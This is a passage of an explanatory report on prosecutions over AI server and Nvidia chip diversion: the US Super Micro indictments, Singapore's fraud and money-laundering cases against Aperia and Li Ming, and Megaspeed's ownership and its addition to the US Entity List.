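The official announcements do not identify Company-1 as Megaspeed or as any of Shao's companies, and they do not divide the $2.5 billion among the customers. The two parts of the case do overlap in time, since Liaw's April messages to Shao came just before or during the weeks when $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China through Company-1. Oreskovic writes only that the new indictment "appears to connect" the earlier charges to Megaspeed.

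Megaspeed is not a defendant. It has said that it is holding an internal inquiry and runs a "legitimate and lawful business".

### The guilty plea and the pending trial

| Defendant | Alleged part | Status on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yih-Shyan Liaw | Steered orders through Company-1, helped to lift compliance holds, sought servers for Megaspeed | Pleaded not guilty, awaiting trial |
| Ruei-Tsang Chang | Steered orders through Company-1, arranged the "friendly" auditor and false leases | Fugitive |
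| Ting-Wei Sun | Acted as broker, prepared replica servers, lied to a Commerce officer | Pleaded guilty to four counts, awaiting sentence |
| Shuwei Shao | Financed servers for Megaspeed and its customers, used companies as fronts, coordinated shipments | Fugitive |

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October to conspiring to break the export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, charges all three men had faced since March. He also pleaded guilty to a further count concerning obstruction of justice. He had a deal with prosecutors and is due to be sentenced in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026).

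The plea makes it much harder to argue that there was no scheme, but a jury would still have to decide what Liaw knew or did from the evidence against Liaw. Sun allegedly dealt with both Liaw and the replica servers and so could be a valuable witness, but a plea deal does not always include a promise to testify.

Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, reports that the court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027, after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to the defence. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not mean that prosecutors suspect the company. Patel wrote before the superseding indictment, which could change the schedule again.

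Chang had not appeared in court by October. Inquisitr, citing the Associated Press, reports that Shao is probably in China and that it was unclear whether he had a lawyer. Scribner (2026) reports in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* that Shao faces the same three conspiracy charges the others faced in March, which together carry up to 30 years in prison. Because two of the four men are out of reach, a court may never test much of what prosecutors allege about the Chinese side of the trade.

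Super Micro ended Sun's contract and its relationships with the others, and Liaw left the board. Super Micro's independent directors began investigating the conduct alleged in the indictment and the company's export compliance more broadly. In August the company said its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. That statement would not cover Liaw, who had already left.

### What does real trade add to the disguise?

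A new shell company has to invent nearly everything about itself. Hao Global, for example, had no ordinary business to point to when it ordered thousands of chips. An established company can tell the truth about its age, staff, bank and past purchases and lie only about where the goods are going, so a seller may find that every fact it checks is correct.

Real trade also helps hide the goods and the money. An extra order from a reseller such as Earthmade Computer looks routine, and a large transfer from abroad is less conspicuous if the company receives such transfers every month.

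Using a real business has drawbacks. Its staff may notice what is happening, its owners have something to lose, and its records give investigators more to read, whereas a shell can disappear. The business's past trade also would not explain an unusually large order. A dealer that normally buys 20 servers a year will attract attention if it orders 2,000.

Patel calls Company-1 a shell, while the Justice Department calls it a "pass-through" company. It had executives and rented warehouses, which is more than Hao Global appears to have had, but prosecutors have published little about whether it also had ordinary customers or ran its own servers. As the orders grew, Company-1's name alone no longer seems to have been enough to make them credible. The alleged scheme then relied on false leases and thousands of replica servers to make it look like a company that could use what it bought.

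Borrowing a Japanese company's name could have helped hide any connection between the new customer and Megaspeed, which Super Micro had already stopped. Japan would also have been a less suspicious destination than Singapore or Malaysia, and it is not one of the five countries in BIS's November 2026 rule. It isn't publicly known whether the Japanese company was an established business or knew what Liaw allegedly wanted from it.

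The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports the Justice Department's statement that one of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. Shao's companies are a stranger choice because this trade, though real, would alarm an American seller who knew about it. Prosecutors have not said in their announcements which of the companies placed the orders. They accuse Shao of hiding whom the orders were for, but not of hiding who owned the companies.

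These disguises can be less convincing when the buyer has an insider at the seller. Lenovo's staff had to judge Hao Global's story for themselves, but Company-1 allegedly had two senior people at the server maker who knew what the compliance team was asking and could prepare the answers.

### Which buyers and users do prosecutors name?

Prosecutors' allegations extend up the supply chain to a co-founder and director of Super Micro, but not to Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Blanche has said that the Justice Department has no evidence that Huang broke the law. Huang told a Senate committee in early December that diversion is hard for Nvidia to control because it probably happens at the level of its "customer's customer's customer". That roughly fits the alleged route, in which Nvidia sold to Super Micro, Super Micro sold to Company-1 and someone in China bought from Company-1.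 Huang also told lawmakers that Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips.

The March indictment mentions only customers in China, while the December indictment identifies a hidden buyer, Megaspeed. Prosecutors have not named Megaspeed's own customers in their announcements, but they describe one as a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military.

"Ties" could mean anything from military ownership to an occasional contract, and a conglomerate may have dozens of subsidiaries that have nothing to do with weapons. Prosecutors present Shao's missile and radar company as part of Shao's background and have not publicly alleged that it received the servers. The military connection is more specific than the general warnings in the Janford indictment, but it does not establish who used the chips or for what.

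None of the named parties is an AI developer, although the quantities would suit one. An order for 256 servers with eight chips each comes to 2,048 chips, the number DeepSeek reported using to train V3. This is probably a coincidence, because engineers often build clusters in powers of two, and nobody has linked that order to DeepSeek. Even so, one message between a salesman and a buyer could concern enough hardware to train a major model in about two months.

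The encrypted messages allegedly included the places in China where the servers were to go, so prosecutors probably have at least some delivery addresses. An address could lead them to a data centre, but they would still need its rental records to find out who was using the servers.

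## Why did Singapore charge server buyers with fraud?

Singapore's prosecutors have charged several server buyers with fraud for allegedly telling Dell, Super Micro or Asus that a Singapore company would use or keep the servers. Singapore doesn't enforce American export controls, but it does punish people who lie to make a deal. Prosecutors can win a conviction without proving that any chip reached China.

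Some of the charges concern the Aperia companies and their senior staff, and others concern Li Ming, a Chinese national who allegedly controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life. The police describe these as separate frauds and have not announced any charge alleging that Li worked with Aperia. All the charges are unproven.

### From the raids to the latest charges

On 26 February 2025, police and customs officers raided 22 locations, arrested nine people and seized paper and electronic records, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). The police were investigating 22 people and companies. The next day, prosecutors charged Li and two Aperia executives, Alan Wei and Aaron Woon. An anonymous tip had prompted the investigation. K Shanmugam, the home affairs and law minister, said the tip had not come from any government,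 according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025).

Prosecutors added charges on 6 March. Chua (2025) reported in *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers* that investigators had seized 42 phones and computers and asked banks for statements. A week later, prosecutors valued the transactions at US$390 million, according to Reuters' *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions*. Devaraj (2025) reported in *Up to $1 million bail offered to 3 men charged with fraud* that about US$250 million of that concerned Wei and Woon and US$140 million concerned Li.

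These figures are the value of the deals, not anyone's losses. US$390 million would buy about 1,700 servers at around $227,000 each, the average price in the failed Thai order in the Zheng case. This estimate is rough because prosecutors have not published the prices or said which chips the servers contained.

More than a year later, on 2 April 2026, prosecutors charged a fourth person, Jenny Lim, the chief financial officer of Aperia International. In July they widened the case to four companies and added charges of money laundering and fraudulent trading. On 13 November they charged two companies that had allegedly bought servers from Aperia International, and Shi Bingzhe, an officer of both.

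| Defendant | Role | Charges | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei | Chief executive of the Aperia companies | 8 of fraud, 3 of money laundering | Contests all charges |
| Aaron Woon | Head of sales, Aperia International | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering | No plea by 1 July 2026 |
| Jenny Lim | Chief financial officer, Aperia International | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering | No plea by 1 July 2026 |
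| Aperia International, Aperia Cloud Services (II), A-Speed Infotech | Aperia companies | 5, 2 and 1 of fraud | Contest all charges |
| Li Ming | Alleged controller of Luxuriate Your Life | 2 of fraud, 3 others | No plea by 1 July 2026; on bail |
| Luxuriate Your Life | Intended buyer of servers from Super Micro | 2 of fraud | Charges pending |
| Shi Bingzhe | Officer of Superphi and NJ Global Financial | 41 connected with money laundering | Charges pending |
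| Superphi, NJ Global Financial | Alleged buyers of Aperia's servers | Money laundering | Charges pending |

Accounts differ on Wei's plea. According to *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud* (2026), none of the four people then facing charges had entered a plea by 1 July. On 7 July, *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips* (Hess, 2026) reported that Wei had pleaded not guilty. *Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026), which covers the 6 July hearing, mentions no plea but quotes Wei's lawyers as saying that Wei and the three Aperia companies would contest everything. The court scheduled their pre-trial conferences for 14 August.

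### What did Aperia allegedly tell its suppliers?

Between November 2023 and February 2025, Wei, Woon and Lim allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) does not give the wording of these statements. Chua describes an earlier version of the Super Micro charge, in which Wei and Woon allegedly promised that the servers would not go to anyone except the authorised recipient or end users.

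The alleged lie was about what would happen to the servers, as it was in the American cases. The police don't accuse the three of hiding who ran Aperia, where they held senior positions. The Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026) lists their job titles.

The term "end user" fits rented computing poorly, so Aperia could argue that a cloud company that keeps its servers and rents them out is their end user, or at least that Aperia honestly believed this. The November 2026 charges make that argument harder. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that Superphi and NJ Global Financial allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) places the transactions between May 2024 and February 2025.

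If that is right, Aperia International was selling servers in the same months that its officers were allegedly telling suppliers an Aperia company would use them. Forty-one resales in about nine months look more like a line of business than a change of plan.

917 servers is a large number for a single reseller. If each held eight chips, they would contain 7,336 chips, more than three times as many as DeepSeek reported using to train V3. At the price in the Thai order, the servers would have cost about US$208 million, not far from the US$250 million that prosecutors attributed to Wei and Woon. Prosecutors have not said whether the two figures cover the same purchases.

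### What did Li Ming allegedly tell Super Micro?

Li allegedly made false statements to Super Micro twice in November 2023. According to the police, he claimed to be an employee of Luxuriate Your Life and said the company would keep the servers and rent them out. The police say they found that he controlled the company.

The business that Li allegedly described would have been ordinary, like Birch Leasing's in the invented example. The name Luxuriate Your Life does not suggest server leasing, just as Janford Realtor's name did not suggest supercomputers.

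In March 2025, prosecutors accused Li of falsely saying that Luxuriate Your Life would be the end user of the servers. By July 2026, they were instead accusing him of falsely saying that the company would hold the servers and lease them out. The newer accusation is probably easier to prove, because a court can decide whether the company meant to keep and lease the servers without deciding whether a leasing company counts as an end user.

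Li's alleged claim to be an employee is unusual among these cases because it concerns who was in charge. In the published American charges, the lies told to sellers were mostly about customers and destinations. Police don't explain why Li would have made the claim, but a supplier may ask fewer questions about an employee's background than an owner's.

### What must prosecutors prove?

The fraud charges fall under section 424B of Singapore's Penal Code, which covers contracts for goods and services. Prosecutors must show that the defendant made a false representation "fraudulently or dishonestly". Under the definition reproduced by the legal website LawPlayer, a representation is false if it is untrue or misleading and the person making it knows that it is, or might be. The representation can be implied, and it can be about someone's state of mind.

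That last part is important because the alleged statements were about the future. A buyer who claims to be keeping a server while already planning to sell it has made a false statement even before the server ships, but a buyer who meant to keep it and later changed course has not. Prosecutors therefore need evidence of what the defendants intended at the time, such as a customer's order that came before the order to Dell.

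Singapore created the offence for frauds without an obvious victim. The standard example is the manipulation of LIBOR, an interest rate once used as a benchmark in contracts worldwide. Banks submitted false figures to influence the rate, but it was hard to show that any particular person had relied on those figures. The Penal Code Review Committee (2018) discussed the problem under the heading "no-outcome fraud".

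Unlike the older offence of cheating, Section 424B doesn't require proof that the defendant deceived someone, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of Section 424B of the Penal Code* (2023). The law firm Rajah & Tann's *New Penal Code Offence* (2023) explains that the lie also doesn't have to be material, meaning it need not have mattered to the supplier's decision. Section 424B took effect on 28 July 2023, about four months before the earliest alleged statements.

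The suppliers are victims in the sense that the buyers allegedly lied to them. They were presumably paid, but they lost the chance to refuse a sale that could get them into trouble under American law. Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia, Dell, Super Micro or Asus of wrongdoing, according to The Edge Singapore.

The offence does not require anyone to have believed the lie, so a buyer could not avoid conviction just by showing that someone at the supplier knew the truth. This could help prosecutors in a case involving Super Micro, whose co-founder allegedly helped buyers get around its compliance staff, according to accusations made in New York. Singapore's police have not alleged that Aperia or Luxuriate Your Life received such help. If either did, that might still affect whether a court considered the buyer dishonest.

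The defence probably has the most room to contest the allegation of dishonesty. The ministry says the offence excludes genuine business mistakes and contract disputes. Wei's lawyers say the deals required compliance with rules in several countries, and they want the authorities to consider "regulatory flux". The American rules did change repeatedly in this period. That could help explain a misunderstanding about who counted as an end user, but it would not explain a knowingly false statement about whether Aperia planned to sell the servers.

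### What does Singapore law say about American export controls?

Singapore enforces export controls that countries have agreed on together, but not those that one country imposes by itself, such as the American limits on AI chips. Vivian Balakrishnan, the foreign minister, told parliament in February 2025 that Singapore had no legal duty to enforce unilateral measures, Chua reports.

The government still expects companies to "take into account" foreign controls and does not condone the use of fraud or dishonest practices to get around them, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026).

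Singapore's expectation that companies respect American export controls is not a legal prohibition. If a Singapore reseller openly told Dell that a server was going to Shanghai and Dell sold it anyway, both companies might have broken American law, but the reseller would not have committed this fraud because it would not have lied to Dell. Dell would almost certainly refuse the sale. The American controls give suppliers a reason to ask about the end user and give some buyers a reason to lie, and Singapore can punish the lie.

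False customs papers are another possible offence. In March 2025 Shanmugam emphasised these more than statements to suppliers. He said declarations to Singapore's agencies about the servers' final destination may have been inaccurate, in which case those agencies had been defrauded too. Customs officers were also investigating possible breaches of import and export laws. But the charges police described in July 2026 concern what the defendants told suppliers.

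The available evidence may explain the difference. To prove that a declared destination was false, investigators need to know where the servers went, which could require records from Malaysia or beyond. But an invoice in Singapore could be enough to show that Aperia had sold a server it had promised to keep.

### Which charges concern hidden control?

Li faces three charges besides fraud, which suggest that he allegedly hid his role behind the names of companies and other people. Deccan Chronicle's *Chinese National Linked To Nvidia Chip Network* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that he also took part in major decisions at Megaspeed. Li's lawyers declined to comment on that report, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Alice Huang associate linked to Nvidia chip smuggling network*.

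In the first charge, brought in March 2025, prosecutors accused Li of gaining unauthorised access to another company's account at the Singapore bank OCBC on 19 June 2024, to make and receive transfers for Luxuriate Your Life. The police now describe the charge as helping someone else to get that access, which is an offence under the Computer Misuse Act. Anyone who checked only Luxuriate Your Life's own account would have missed these transfers.

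Li also allegedly abetted a director of another company in failing to use reasonable diligence. Under the Companies Act, directors have to pay proper attention to what their company does, even if someone else gives the orders. A nominee director who signs documents without checking them may therefore commit an offence, and so may the person who set up the arrangement. The police don't name the director or the company, or say whether it is the company with the bank account.

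Prosecutors argued in court against releasing Li in March 2025, saying that he and his wife were closely associated with a nominee shareholder of a company in the case. A shareholder has a different role from a director, so this statement doesn't identify the director.

Fraudulent trading charges apply to anyone who knowingly takes part in running a company for a fraudulent purpose. They suit cases of hidden control because prosecutors can charge whoever makes the decisions, whatever their title. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison, compared with 20 for each count of fraud, two for the bank account charge and one for the director charge.

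Police said the charges against the four companies in July were the first against companies in these investigations. Under the charges, statements by key officers, or by Li as controller, count as statements by the company. The only penalty a court can impose on a company is a fine, which may seriously threaten an established trading business but has little effect on a shell company with no money in the bank.

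### Following the money and the servers

Wei, Woon and Lim are charged with money laundering over what they allegedly did with the proceeds. Wei bought a house worth about S$55 million (US$43 million) in 2024, allegedly using about S$38 million from the fraud. Police have barred its sale. He faces two further charges for allegedly receiving S$5.8 million in his personal bank accounts, including S$3.2 million from crime. Woon and Lim each allegedly received S$1.2 million, including about S$1 million in criminal proceeds.

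Some of this money seems to have come through normal company channels. Prosecutors told the court in March 2025 that Wei was believed to have received a dividend of at least S$10 million, and that Woon had received a bonus of at least S$1 million. A dividend or bonus isn't suspicious in itself, and if Aperia did not lie to its suppliers, the money was just profit, so these charges depend heavily on the fraud charges.

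The case against Shi applies the same law to hardware. AsiaOne reports that Shi allegedly had reasonable grounds to believe that the 917 servers were the benefits of Aperia International's fraud. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) says the 41 charges are for consenting to money laundering by Superphi and NJ Global Financial. The legal argument is that a server obtained by lying is itself the proceeds of crime, so a later buyer with good reason to suspect this can also be guilty.

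This lets prosecutors pursue the next buyer in the chain without relying on American export controls. In principle, they could also pursue whoever bought from Superphi, if that buyer had enough reason to be suspicious and was within reach of Singapore's courts. Accounts of the charges do not name any later buyer.

### Does it matter where the servers went?

Shanmugam said in March 2025 that the servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia, but he did not know whether they had stayed there. He saw some basis for assuming they had been sent elsewhere, but declined to speculate. Singapore asked the United States and Malaysia for help, because the American suppliers had relevant documents and Malaysia would have records of any later shipment. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was taking steps to find out whether anyone had broken Malaysian law, according to Bernama's *Govt To Determine Any Laws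 Breached In Alleged Shipment*.

The fraud charges make this gap less damaging. A prosecutor in Singapore can rely on emails to suppliers, company records and the movement of money. Prosecutors don't have to prove which chips were inside the servers. This helps their case, because Shanmugam would say only that officials had assessed that the chips might be Nvidia's. In the American cases, by contrast, the type of chip and the destination are part of the offence.

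Foreign evidence would still help. For example, if Aperia claimed that the servers had remained under its control in a Malaysian data centre, Malaysian records could show whether that was true. Singapore has struggled to get information from abroad. In a November 2026 statement, mainly about a separate inquiry into Megaspeed, the ministry said that Super Micro had given limited cooperation and that repeated requests to the US Justice Department and the FBI had produced little. *Singapore Authorities Contradict Super Micro's (NASDAQ: SMCI) Cooperation Claims* (Prior, 2026) reports that Super Micro had said it cooperated.

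The disadvantage of charging fraud is that a trial may reveal very little about who is using the chips. If Aperia's officers lied, they committed the offence whether the real user was a Malaysian bank or a Chinese AI developer. A judge may want to know the destination when deciding how serious the lie was, but a guilty verdict would not depend on it. Hess describes the servers as rerouted to China, while the police statement on the July charges does not mention China.

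Charging the buyers with fraud is a sensible compromise for Singapore. The country can punish dishonest companies on its own territory without waiting for every other country in the chain, and the American prosecutions have rarely identified the final user either. The fraud charges are much less useful to anyone who wants to know which organisation trained a model on the servers. To find out, Singapore would have to investigate further than its fraud law requires, and much of the evidence would be outside its borders.

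### Was DeepSeek involved?

Many reports on the case mention DeepSeek, largely because of the timing. Its free AI assistant caused American technology stocks to lose around US$1 trillion in value in January 2025, and American officials began to examine whether it had bought restricted Nvidia chips through countries such as Singapore. The raids came a month later. Shanmugam said Singapore's investigation was independent and that the United States had not asked for it.

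When a reporter asked whether any of the chips had gone to China, and to DeepSeek in particular, Shanmugam neither confirmed nor denied it. He said the government would share that information at an appropriate time if it had it. None of the charges the police have described mentions DeepSeek. The alleged false statements began more than a year before DeepSeek launched its assistant, which is consistent with a connection to DeepSeek or to almost any other Chinese AI company.

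Nvidia said it had no reason to believe that DeepSeek had obtained controlled products from Singapore. A Singapore minister, Tan See Leng, told parliament that Nvidia products physically delivered to Singapore accounted for less than 1 per cent of the company's revenue. Nvidia's revenue was about $130 billion in the year to January 2025, and 1 per cent of that is more than three times the value of the transactions in this case. The minister's figure may also leave out servers that Dell or Super Micro sold, so it is weak evidence about whether DeepSeek could have received some of these.

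## Who owned and controlled Megaspeed?

Megaspeed International rents out computing power and is the alleged hidden customer in the Shao charges. It is also one of the companies that Singapore's police and customs officers began investigating in February 2025. Neither Singapore nor the United States has announced charges against it. The company became widely known in November 2026, after news reports that its former executive Alice Huang had had an affair with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive.

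Megaspeed's purchases were much larger than those in the Singapore fraud cases. Its affiliates imported at least US$4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). At the price in the failed Thai order, that amount would buy about 20,000 servers, or 160,000 chips, though newer servers cost more.

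On paper, Megaspeed belongs to another Singapore company, Swiftdata, and a Singaporean named Tan Yong Pong is the only director of both. Officials in Singapore and the United States say that Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident, was Megaspeed's chief executive in June 2025.

### The owners on record

Megaspeed started in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). *THE MEGASPEED MYSTERY* (Cheong and Lim, 2025) describes 7Road as a Chinese gaming company with ties to state-backed investors. Those ties predate two changes of ownership, so they don't show that the Chinese state has a stake in Megaspeed now.

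Liang reports that Megaspeed changed owners twice in 2023. In March, the company took the name Megaspeed and Huang Le Limited became its owner. Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, became a director and the managing director that month. In November, the newly formed Swiftdata became the sole owner, and Alice Huang stopped being a director.

Alice Huang probably owned Huang Le Limited, since it has her name, but the name doesn't prove it. The November change, which removed her name from both the ownership and the board, is harder to interpret. She could have sold the business or kept it and registered it in another name, and the dates fit either explanation.

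Reusing the 2015 company also made Megaspeed look more established than it was. A supplier that looked it up in early 2024 would have found a company more than eight years old, although Bloomberg dates its founding to 2023. Reusing an old company is legal and fairly common, and nobody has shown that the owners did it to mislead suppliers.

Cheong and Lim went looking for Tan Yong Pong in October 2025. Tan, then 54, had started his first two businesses in 1996 and several more since, most of which no longer exist. At his registered home, a family member said he didn't live there and was believed to be in China. Tan also owns a company called Monster Investment. The reporters went to its address, a co-working space in Jurong East, in western Singapore, where a receptionist found no record of the company in the membership database. Megaspeed's office, in the business district, showed no signs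 of activity.

Swiftdata was also hard to find. It had an address in a Jurong East office building until April 2026, when it changed its registered address to a unit in Midview City, according to *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm* (Liang, 2026). An interior design firm had already been working in that unit for four years, its co-founder confirmed to The Straits Times (*Owner of Megaspeed, once led by Jensen Huang's alleged lover Alice Huang*, AsiaOne, 2026).

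Swiftdata therefore looks like a shell company. That isn't suspicious in itself, because a parent company that only holds shares doesn't need an office, and many small companies register at their accountant's address. Registering at an interior design firm is more unusual. The missing record of Monster Investment is weaker evidence, since the company may have moved out.

Tan manages Megaspeed as a director, but Swiftdata holds all of its shares, so whoever owns Swiftdata ultimately owns Megaspeed. Neither government identified that person in its November 2026 statements about the investigation.

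Singapore requires every company to have at least one director who ordinarily lives there, and foreign owners often pay a local nominee to fill the position. Tan's name alone is therefore weak evidence of who controlled Megaspeed, but this practice doesn't show that he was a nominee. He could equally have been running his own business from abroad.

### The subsidiaries

The best-documented subsidiary is Speedmatrix, a wholly owned Malaysian company with an office in Johor, across the border from Singapore. It reportedly received more than 200 shipments of restricted technology between June 2024 and June 2025 (Chuah, 2026, *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*).

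Malaysia's trade ministry says that Speedmatrix imports its own servers and AI chips and uses them in rented data centres. The ministry had visited those data centres, and Megaspeed had cited official checks in its defence. But the ministry called the visits routine monitoring and denied that it had cleared Megaspeed, according to *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (Tan, 2026).

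Megaspeed has a second Malaysian subsidiary, MSFusion, and one in Thailand, Megaspeed (Thailand). A fourth subsidiary, PT Megaspeed International, may be Malaysian or Indonesian. The US rule that added it to the Entity List puts it under Malaysia, and Liang also calls it Malaysian. But "PT" is the Indonesian abbreviation for a limited company, while private companies in Malaysia use "Sdn Bhd", as Speedmatrix and MSFusion do.

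Malaysia's trade ministry counts only Speedmatrix and MSFusion as Malaysian, according to *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* (Faisal, 2026), which also includes Indonesia among the countries concerned. Utusan Malaysia's headline, *Hanya 2 syarikat Malaysia disenarai AS* ("Only two Malaysian companies listed by the US", 2026), gives the same count. PT Megaspeed International is therefore probably an Indonesian company, perhaps with an address in Malaysia.

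A cloud company has ordinary reasons to set up a subsidiary in each country where it works, such as hiring staff and importing equipment. The subsidiaries' names could still make a supplier's hold on the company harder to enforce. Super Micro's compliance staff put a hold on Megaspeed in February 2025. Neither Speedmatrix nor MSFusion has "Megaspeed" in its name, so anyone enforcing such a hold would have needed to know who owned them.

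### Alice Huang's role

The company records and the officials' accounts differ most for the period after November 2023.

| Period | Owner in company records | Director in company records | Who ran the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to November 2023 | Huang Le Limited | Alice Huang | Alice Huang, as managing director |
| November 2023 to August 2025 | Swiftdata | No longer Alice Huang | Alice Huang was chief executive in June 2025, according to both governments |
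| Since August 2025 | Swiftdata | Tan Yong Pong, sole director by October 2025 | Tan Yong Pong signed a November 2026 statement as chairman and chief executive |

Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs describes Alice Huang as Megaspeed's "then-CEO, Chairperson, and one of the key controllers". The US Department of Justice (2026), in a joint statement with the Commerce Department, also says she was chief executive at the time of an inspection in June 2025. She had left the board about 19 months earlier. This wasn't improper, because a chief executive doesn't have to be a director. But the reported shipments to Speedmatrix all took place in those 19 months, when a supplier who checked Megaspeed's list of directors would not have found her name.

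The phrase "one of the key controllers" implies there were others, but the ministry names none of them. Li Ming may have been one, if the Wall Street Journal is right about his part in major decisions.

Police in Singapore interviewed Alice Huang on 24 June 2025 and took her passport, because she lived abroad and might not have come back. They concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to downplay her role. In February 2026 Singapore gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning. She got her passport back on 26 February and left the same day.

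The police's assessment is the strongest official evidence that she had more power at Megaspeed than she admitted, but no court has tested the evidence because a stern warning is an alternative to prosecution. The ministry has not published what she said or which documents contradicted her. Li allegedly played down his role at Luxuriate Your Life in a similar way, but to a supplier, and he faces fraud charges.

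The police also investigated whether servers exported to Malaysia had then gone elsewhere, contrary to declarations made in Singapore. In February 2026, after consulting the Attorney-General's Chambers, they concluded that they had insufficient evidence that she had committed any offence over those declarations.

To charge her, they would probably have needed to show that a declaration was false and that she was responsible for it. The ministry doesn't say which of these they couldn't show. The police are still investigating Megaspeed, so they evidently haven't ruled out false declarations.

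Megaspeed says that Alice Huang left the company on 30 August 2025 and has no current role. The police still had her passport at the time. Megaspeed did not answer when The Straits Times asked what position she had held. Its account concerns her formal job, which she could have given up while keeping shares or influence, though nobody has published evidence that she kept either. Reuters could not reach her for comment, according to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026).

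Some US authorities also suspect her of having ties to Chinese espionage. China calls the accusations "groundless", according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Singapore did not investigate her for espionage. Even if the accusations were true, they would not show who owned Megaspeed, because a spy can work for a company someone else owns.

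### Which inquiries are still open?

As of 12 November 2026, Singapore's police were investigating Megaspeed and six people other than Alice Huang. None of the six, whom the ministry does not name, had been in Singapore since the inquiry began in February 2025. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, said on 24 November that the investigation was continuing.

The US inquiry began earlier, in 2024, when the Commerce Department's monitoring for chip diversion found what the department called suspicious activity. The Justice Department took the lead in the criminal investigation after the June 2025 inspection. In their joint statement, the two departments promised action over "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

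### The Entity List addition

On 23 November 2026, BIS added seven companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organisations that need a licence to receive US-controlled goods. Six were Megaspeed, its parent Swiftdata and the four subsidiaries. The seventh was Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore that had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix.

BIS acted because of a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips, according to the rule as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). BIS did not find that any of the companies had diverted chips.

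Under the test in an earlier notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), officials need only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, is doing so, or poses a significant risk of doing so. A committee from several government departments decides, without taking public comment first. Prosecutors, by contrast, would have to prove to a jury beyond reasonable doubt that somebody had broken the law.

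Liang quotes a more accusatory passage in the rule, where BIS states that the government had determined the companies to be "acting contrary to" American security or foreign policy interests. That phrase describes the general category for listing and is not a finding that the companies had sent chips to China, since the specific reason BIS gives is the risk.

The companies now need a licence for anything covered by US export rules, including spare parts, and BIS will refuse applications by default. The listing doesn't take away the chips they already have. It may also have had little effect on new purchases from Nvidia, which had put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list 17 months earlier.

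Malaysia's response could do more damage. Faisal reports that the trade ministry said the country's investment agency would advise every data centre operator not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. Speedmatrix depends on rented data centres, so it could own thousands of working servers and have nowhere to run them.

The date of the listing is a poor guide to when BIS got its evidence. BIS had been investigating for about two years and had added no companies to the list since October 2025. Reuters had reported that the Trump administration was holding back more than 100 other candidates, including DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Then the news about the two Huangs broke, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, publicly complained that Megaspeed was not on the list. BIS added it about two weeks after the news.

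Bessent also asked whether Nvidia had made a serious effort to avoid selling to "what were obviously pass-through shell companies". That description may fit Swiftdata, but it fits Speedmatrix poorly if Malaysia's trade ministry is right that the company uses its own servers in local data centres. Speedmatrix could still have sent other servers abroad, but Bessent offered no evidence about how many, if any, had left Malaysia.

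Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. It has hired an American law firm to count its AI chips and verify its compliance practices (Cheong, 2026, *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance*). The law firm works for Megaspeed, so outsiders may doubt its conclusions, but an inventory with serial numbers and locations would be much easier to check than a general denial. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that it will use every legal option to protect its reputation.

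BIS had to list the subsidiaries by name because it has suspended a rule that would have covered them automatically. That rule extends the restrictions on listed companies to any company they own at least half of (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The suspension now runs until 10 January 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026).

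Until then, a new Megaspeed subsidiary would not be on the list unless BIS added it. Even if the rule returns, its coverage will depend on who owns a company's shares. BIS listed no individuals in November, so the rule would not automatically cover a new company owned directly by the people behind Megaspeed.

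## Can a company train AI on chips that someone else owns?

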